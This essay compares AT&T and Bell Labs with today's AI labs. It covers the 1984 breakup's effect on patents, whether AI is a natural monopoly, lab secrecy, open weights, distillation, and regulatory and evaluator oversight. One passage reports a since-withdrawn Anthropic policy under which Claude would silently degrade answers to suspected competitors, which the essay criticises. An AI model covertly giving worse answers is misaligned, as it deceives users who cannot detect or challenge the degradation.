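Showalter and Edelson think Google repeated the pattern. In 2017 its researchers introduced the transformer, a design that lets a language model process a whole text in parallel, which makes it practical to train on far more data. Google trained a conversational model called LaMDA in 2020 but didn't release it, and its lead engineers left in frustration the following year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Google's executives saw it as a threat to the company's existence, called in the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and released a chatbot, Bard, four months later.

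Google can't have been hiding the transformer, because it published the paper, and OpenAI was building models on it by 2018. But Google did hold back a product. According to news reports cited by Showalter and Edelson, executives thought a chatbot would damage Google's reputation, a reason unrelated to protecting search profits. Language models make confident mistakes, and people go to Google to find things out. Cost may have mattered too, since generating an answer takes more computing than returning a list of links.

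OpenAI's timing also fits the theory poorly. OpenAI had no search business to protect, yet it didn't release a chatbot until late 2022, and Google was only months behind. Still, Google's caution is hard to separate from its monopoly. It had more to lose from an embarrassing chatbot because so many people already relied on its search engine. AT&T's records show why its managers suppressed the answering machine. Without similar evidence from inside Google, captured innovation is a plausible but unproven explanation for the delay.

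Showalter and Edelson also argue that Google tied the technology to its old products by adding Gemini, Bard's successor, to Photos and Search. The argument looked more convincing in 2024 than it does now. According to The Next Web, Gemini had about 750 million monthly users by the end of 2025, so Google has a large AI product as well as AI features in its older ones.

### The 1984 breakup

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in November 1974, and this time the suit led to a breakup. Under a settlement announced in January 1982, AT&T gave up its local operating companies on 1 January 1984, and they became seven independent "Baby Bells". AT&T kept the long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Labs. The local companies no longer had any reason to favour Western Electric, whose share of their equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

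Watzinger and Schnitzer measured what happened to innovation by counting patents filed by inventors living in the United States. They took 232 narrow technology groups in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974, and compared them with 6,144 related groups in which it had not. Patenting in the two sets moved together from 1970 until 1982 and then diverged. The average gap was 14.2 patents a year in each of 75 broader fields, or

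14.2 × 75 = 1,065 extra patents a year

| Patents | Change after the breakup |
|---|---|
| All US inventors, in Bell's fields | +19% |
| The same, without Bell's own patents | +21% |
| Bell and its successor companies | −24% |
| Bell's patents among the most-cited 10% | +37% |

The 19% is fairly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 31%, but the increase seems real. Research spending by other telecommunications companies rose from about 4% of sales to about 6% in 1983, so they weren't just patenting more of what they already did. Inventors also tried a wider range of approaches. In 1956, by contrast, free access to Bell's patents had produced no visible increase in telecommunications patents, apparently because competitors needed customers who were free to buy from them. The opening of the network to outside equipment in 1977 doesn't show up in the patent counts either, although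 modems are only a small part of the fields studied.

The figures for Bell itself are less reliable. To estimate how many patents Bell would have filed without the breakup, Watzinger and Schnitzer used a weighted average of patenting at IBM, Kodak and General Electric, which had matched Bell's up to 1981. IBM makes up 49% of that average, and the government dropped its antitrust case against IBM the same day it announced the AT&T settlement. If that encouraged IBM to patent more, the comparison exaggerates Bell's decline.

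Patents also miss much of what people admire about Bell Labs. Shannon's information theory, for example, would barely show up in them. Watzinger and Schnitzer note that work done there between 1982 and 1990 led to four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards, the highest honour in computing. They also quote a 1989 magazine report that AT&T's research and development budget had grown from about $2 billion to $2.7 billion since the breakup, and that around a tenth of Bell Labs' budget still went to basic research. Bell Labs' president, Ian Ross, said ideas were becoming products about 30% faster.

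The damage took longer to appear. AT&T spun off Bell Labs with its equipment business as Lucent in 1996. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel ten years later, and Nokia bought the combined company in 2016. In 2026 Marcus Weldon, who had run Bell Labs from 2013 to 2021, publicly attacked Nokia's cuts. IEEE ComSoc's *After Bell Labs*, from an engineers' society, reports his estimate that the staff had fallen from over 1,200 to about 600. Weldon accepted that reorganisation might explain some of the drop. Nokia replied that Bell Labs was "entering a new chapter" and remained deeply important to the company. (The 25,000 employees of the early 1980s included people developing equipment, so that figure isn't directly comparable.)

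Many other corporate laboratories shrank or closed in the same decades, so the breakup doesn't explain all of this. But it did remove the guaranteed customers. Nokia has annual sales of about €20 billion and strong competitors, and it can't add the cost of physics research to everyone's telephone bill. The patent study ends in 1990, so it can't show whether the gain in telecommunications inventions was worth the slow loss of a laboratory like Bell Labs.

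### Who pays for AI research

Google, with its search profits, comes closest to AT&T's position, and in 2024 a federal court found that it was a monopolist in search. The Next Web reports that its parent, Alphabet, spent $91.4 billion on capital investments in 2025 and planned to roughly double that in 2026. Bell Labs' peak budget was about $7 billion in today's money, although much of Alphabet's spending is on data centres that serve customers as well as research.

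OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on investors. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and Anthropic raised $30 billion. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, note that the frontier companies were still losing a lot of money, probably because they were spending so much on research and growth. Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic can't count on a regulated return, as AT&T's shareholders could, and they can stop investing if they lose patience with long-term projects.

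### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

If one AI company ended up with the whole market, it might have AT&T's freedom to pay for research, along with AT&T's reasons to protect its existing business. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman think this could happen because AI has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and two firms would split it into Q₁ and Q₂, the condition is

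C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

One argument that AI tends toward monopoly is that training a model is expensive and answering each question is cheap, so a second company duplicates the training cost without much benefit. Another is that a popular model collects more data from its users, which helps improve it and attracts still more users. Proposed remedies include regulating AI companies somewhat like utilities and creating a public alternative.

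Goldstein and Salib dispute nearly every step of this argument. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the best model within the past few years. Prices have fallen quickly, from $10 per million units of input text for OpenAI's o3 to $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. User data matters less than it did, because companies now improve models largely by training them on problems with checkable answers.

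Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that followers can catch up cheaply. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, and by late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a better model for a little over $5 million. They cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of capability halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a $1 billion model two years later would cost about $125 million.

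They are persuasive about the present market, but some of their numbers make the case look stronger than it is. The $5 million cost they cite for DeepSeek excludes the research that made the training run possible, as they acknowledge. They also compare a single $1 billion training run with OpenAI's $13 billion of revenue in 2025, and conclude that fixed costs are small. But a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep paying for new models and a great deal of research between them. They also leave out chips and cloud computing, which they agree look more concentrated. Schnitzer and Watzinger think a breakup is most likely to help when a company controls something its competitors need, as AT&T did with local lines. In AI, that is more likely to be computing power than the models.

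Fast imitation benefits customers, but it also creates the problem Nelson described. If competitors can match an expensive advance within months, the company that paid for it keeps only a small share of the value. Goldstein and Salib think the balance is about right, since a leading lab earns high profits for a short time and then has to invent something else. They warn that utility-style regulation would be a disaster for such a fast-moving technology. Bell Labs is an obvious counterexample for research, but the decades customers waited to plug in a modem may support the warning.

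A short lead seems to favour research that can become a product quickly. In his April 2026 interview about DeepMind's return to start-up habits, Hassabis called the competition "ferocious" and said the lab had needed to "ship things really quickly". The Next Web also reports his claim that Google and DeepMind had produced about 90% of the breakthroughs behind modern AI. He has an interest in a high figure, but important parts of the work, including the transformer, date from before ChatGPT, when Google was under much less pressure. At the time of the interview, Hassabis was also running Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company central to his long-term ambitions, in what he called a "second workday" that started at about ten at night.

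## What AI labs share and who can hold them to account

A company whose lead lasts only a few months has good reason to keep its methods secret. Google published the transformer in 2017. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a DeepMind researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," and reports a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. According to a blog post by Joshua Berkowitz, DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year and that deciding early what is publishable saves people wasted work. Both accounts can be right, because a six-month delay does little harm to a paper on protein folding but can last longer than a company's lead in language models.

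### What the labs publish

Frontier labs publish a lot about what their models do. A major release usually comes with a system card, or model card, which reports the model's test results and known risks. Free Systems' *Model Cards* indexes 28 of these from nine labs, and lists the September 2026 card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. In October and November OpenAI also published mathematical results, a benchmark for laboratory science, and an account of an automated system that found 948 security holes in the Linux kernel and wrote patches for them. Anyone can use the mathematical results, as anyone could use Shannon's.

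The labs explain much less about how to make a model, whereas Bell taught its licensees how to make transistors in 1952. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information they might disclose, such as where they got their training data and how much energy they used. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025.

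That looks like a collapse, but the researchers had raised the bar for several items and added four companies. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each, or 86 in total. Without them, the average would have been

(13 × 40.69 − 86) ÷ 9 ≈ 49

So the newcomers explain roughly half the fall. Stricter marking must explain some of the rest, but some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but withheld them in 2025. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29, Anthropic's by 5 and Google's by 6.

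Training data and computing power were among the subjects AI companies disclosed least about. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Google and OpenAI got no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Companies were more willing to publish test results, but none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. That makes the results hard to interpret, because a model can do well on questions it has already seen. The index covers models that the companies have since replaced, including Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, so practices may have changed.

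Labs can also hold back findings that would embarrass them. Four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, as quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. In spring 2026 the New York Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that Chris Lehane, a senior OpenAI lobbyist, had killed or sidelined five research projects, including one on AI's environmental impact and one on how ChatGPT steers people's career decisions. Lehane's explanation was "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics", whereas Bell Labs did both.

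Kyle Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, sees OpenAI as deciding which of its problems the public may discuss. He contrasts it with Anthropic, which published research on users who regretted letting Claude make personal decisions for them, though he adds that Anthropic is selective too. It's unclear whether OpenAI had finished any of the five studies, so outsiders can't tell whether it dropped projects or hid results, which would be more serious.

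They therefore depend on employees, who may not feel free to talk. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, describes DeepMind staff in London objecting to a contract clause against disparaging the company. One of them thought the clause was meant to intimidate people, even if no court would enforce it. Google said it doesn't apply the clause to former employees and has changed the contracts of new employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Researchers still want it to change the old contracts. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, partly credits Google's change of position to Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had protested against the company's work for Israel.

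OpenAI parted with three safety researchers at about the same time and told CBS News that they had broken its rules on confidential material (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Abdullahi thinks the case raises questions about independent testing (*OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*, 2026). It might, but any company, including Bell, would dismiss people for some kinds of leak, so a lot depends on what the information was.

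### Why free patents would do little

If a court ordered OpenAI to license all its patents free of charge, its competitors would gain very little, because AI labs rely much more on secrecy than on patents. A patent has to describe the invention publicly, so a licence mainly removes a legal barrier to using something people can already read about. Google holds an American patent on the transformer, but its competitors all use the design anyway.

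A newcomer lacks a trained model's weights, the know-how to train one, good data and enough computing power. An owner can share the first three and still have them, but a chip running one company's training job can't run another's at the same time. A court could order the owner of computing power to sell access on fair terms, but that would be closer to the rules for connecting to telephone lines than to the 1956 patent licences.

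### Other ways to open up AI

The closest counterpart to Bell's licences is the release of open weights. Bell's licensees learned to manufacture transistors, but outsiders who download open weights get a working model that the developer can't take back, usually without what they would need to make it themselves. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A Swiss public consortium has released a model complete with its data and training code, so full disclosure is possible, at least for an organisation that isn't competing with companies like OpenAI.

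Open weights have still spread the technology widely. Mozilla puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. But developers release these weights voluntarily and can keep their next models closed.

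Courts can also order a company to share data. In September 2025 the judge in the Google search case refused to break up the company, but ordered it to give qualified competitors some data about its index of web pages and some records of what users search for and click on. Google does not have to share its ranking algorithms or advertising data. Google appealed in January 2026 and the government appealed the following month, so the order may change. A similar order against an AI lab would probably achieve less. If Goldstein and Salib are right, user data matters less to AI models than to search engines. Chatbot conversations are also harder to share safely than records of clicks.

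Another possibility is guaranteed access, a duty to let any customer use a model on equal terms. Customers could build products on the model, but its weights and training methods would stay closed, and the owner's decisions could still disrupt those products. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which changed how programs connected to GPT-3.5 and left hundreds of applications facing a costly move.

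Equal access would also conflict with vetting. According to Saunders, Anthropic chose which fifty or so organisations could use its Mythos model, whose ability to find security weaknesses makes it risky to offer to everyone. A law requiring equal access would need an exception for dangerous uses, and a company could stretch that exception to shut out competitors. For years, AT&T justified its ban on other companies' equipment by saying it was protecting the telephone network.

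Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and some competitors do it without permission. It can transfer much of the stronger model's behaviour, but not its weights or original training data. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using distillation to build competing models. In a November 2026 article, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters reported that one American official saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

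Andy Konwinski recounts in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that Anthropic tried to stop this kind of copying with a policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Researchers objected and Anthropic backed down. In one respect the policy was worse than AT&T's ban on attachments, because a customer who got a degraded answer wouldn't know there was anything to challenge. AT&T had to file its terms of service publicly, so the makers of a plastic cup could read the ban and challenge it.

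### The dispute over openness

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, draws on the history of the telephone to argue for openness in AI. In Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026), he argues that the internet grew because governments stopped the owners of infrastructure from closing it off. His examples include the 1956 decree, IBM's separation of software from hardware, and equal access to telephone lines. He wants governments to do the same for AI's data, computing power and models before a few companies control them all. He thinks most of the benefit will come from applications that other people build.

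Wheeler is right that the openness was no accident, but he makes it sound easier than it was. The free patent licensing of 1956 didn't visibly help telephone innovation while AT&T could still keep competitors out, so the history supports his case for access rules better than it supports patent licensing. His evidence on models is also dated. He cites research giving closed models about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, but the usage share is hard to reconcile with the OpenRouter rankings in August. His figure for computing power, that three companies control about two-thirds of the world's cloud capacity, is more worrying.

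In *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, the law professor Jonathan Barnett (2026) thinks regulators are trying to punish offences nobody has committed yet. AI developers typically have deals with several cloud companies, so no one provider can easily shut them out, and the cloud companies' money helps new developers get started. He also points to Nokia and BlackBerry, which looked unbeatable until the iPhone. This is a good argument against breaking companies up now. It's weaker against rules on access, since telephone companies had spent decades excluding competitors by the time the FCC acted, and waiting for proof of harm did a lot of damage.

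Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, is more concerned about researchers. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and university scientists can hardly work on the best systems without joining a private lab. He proposes a research commons, an institution with public and philanthropic funding, ample computing power and access to the best models. He admits that its budget would never match the labs', but hopes that having fewer resources would lead its researchers to pursue ideas the labs overlook.

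Openness also spreads dangerous abilities. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse customers, watch for misuse and fix faults. Once it has released the weights it can do none of this, and users can train away the safeguards. Transistors were used in missiles, but someone with a licence to make transistors would still have had to build the missile. A lab may sometimes even choose not to acquire dangerous knowledge. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told staff to stop using its AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*.

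Konwinski accepts that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. He replies that safety comes from correcting errors, and that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could openly challenge assumptions. Aviation only partly supports his argument, because investigators publish what went wrong after a crash, but nobody may sell an airliner without a regulator's approval. His commons would also need a gatekeeper to decide whom to admit. A public gatekeeper with published rules would be better than a company's private judgement, but it wouldn't allow the permissionless research he admires in the early internet.

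Supporters of open weights can also reply that secrecy gives a lead of only about four months. That is an average for general ability, and the lead may be longer for the most dangerous skills. Even four months is useful if defenders use the time well, for instance by patching the Linux kernel. So there's a reasonable case for releasing some capabilities late rather than never. According to Mozilla, policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

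### Who oversaw Bell and who oversees the labs

Bell's regulators were slow, and AT&T sometimes outmanoeuvred them, but they could inspect its accounts because they had to decide which costs were reasonable. That access let federal investigators in the 1930s count the thousands of patents that Bell owned but didn't use. Nobody outside OpenAI can make a similar count of the studies it has shelved.

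The FCC could also order AT&T to connect other companies' equipment, and the court that approved the 1956 decree kept the power to enforce and change it. The 1982 breakup settlement was formally a modification of that decree. Judge Greene supervised the companies under the modified decree until Congress replaced it with a new telecommunications law in 1996.

No single body has comparable powers over an AI lab. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives the state no general right to inspect a model. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025 that gives developers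 72 hours to report incidents.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to demand documents, test models itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission must protect trade secrets, so much of what it learns will stay private.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order said this was not a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto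 AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as licensing in practice. That seems fair, since a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days will not regard a government request as optional. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, whereas AT&T's customers could read the FCC's decisions.

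The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Axios reported later in October that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. FTC investigations are mostly confidential, but they often end in a settlement that binds a company for 20 years. Such a settlement would be the closest thing in AI to Bell's consent decree, although it would probably concern safety claims and privacy rather than competition.

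The outside evaluators with the most access to the labs have no legal power over them. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November, announcing an arrangement with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These evaluators probably understand the technology better than most regulators do, and Bell never had anything quite like them. But the labs granted this access voluntarily, and could presumably decline to renew it after a damaging report.

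| Overseer | Can compel | Can inspect | Can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell's rate commissions and the FCC | Prices, accounts, connection of equipment | Company books | Yes |
| Court under the 1956 decree | Compliance with the decree | Evidence brought before it | Yes |
| California | Safety plans, model reports, incident reports | No general right | Summaries of incidents |
| European Commission | Documents, changes to models, fines | Models | Partly, because of trade secrets |
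| US pre-release framework | Nothing officially, but export controls stand behind it | Models before release | Has declined to so far |
| FTC | Documents and testimony | Whatever it subpoenas | Mainly when it brings or settles a case |
| Evaluators inside labs | Nothing | What the lab agrees to show | Yes, with redactions |

More regulation would not necessarily weaken the leading labs. AT&T's objections at the FCC helped delay its would-be rival MCI for six years. In *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*, Paul Nemitz (2026) suspects that the auditing rules OpenAI now recommends would keep out all but rich companies. Nemitz, a former European Commission official, points out that OpenAI opposed a stricter California safety bill in 2024 and, according to two campaign groups, helped weaken the EU's code of practice for AI.

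His evidence doesn't entirely fit his suspicion. A company that wanted regulation to keep out competitors might have welcomed the California bill. OpenAI's behaviour looks more like ordinary resistance to regulation, combined with a wish to help write any rules that do pass. How much regulation hinders new competitors also depends on its details. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up can ignore most of them. Requiring government approval before release is riskier for newcomers, especially under unpublished rules, because an established lab already has lawyers and contacts in Washington and can survive a delay.
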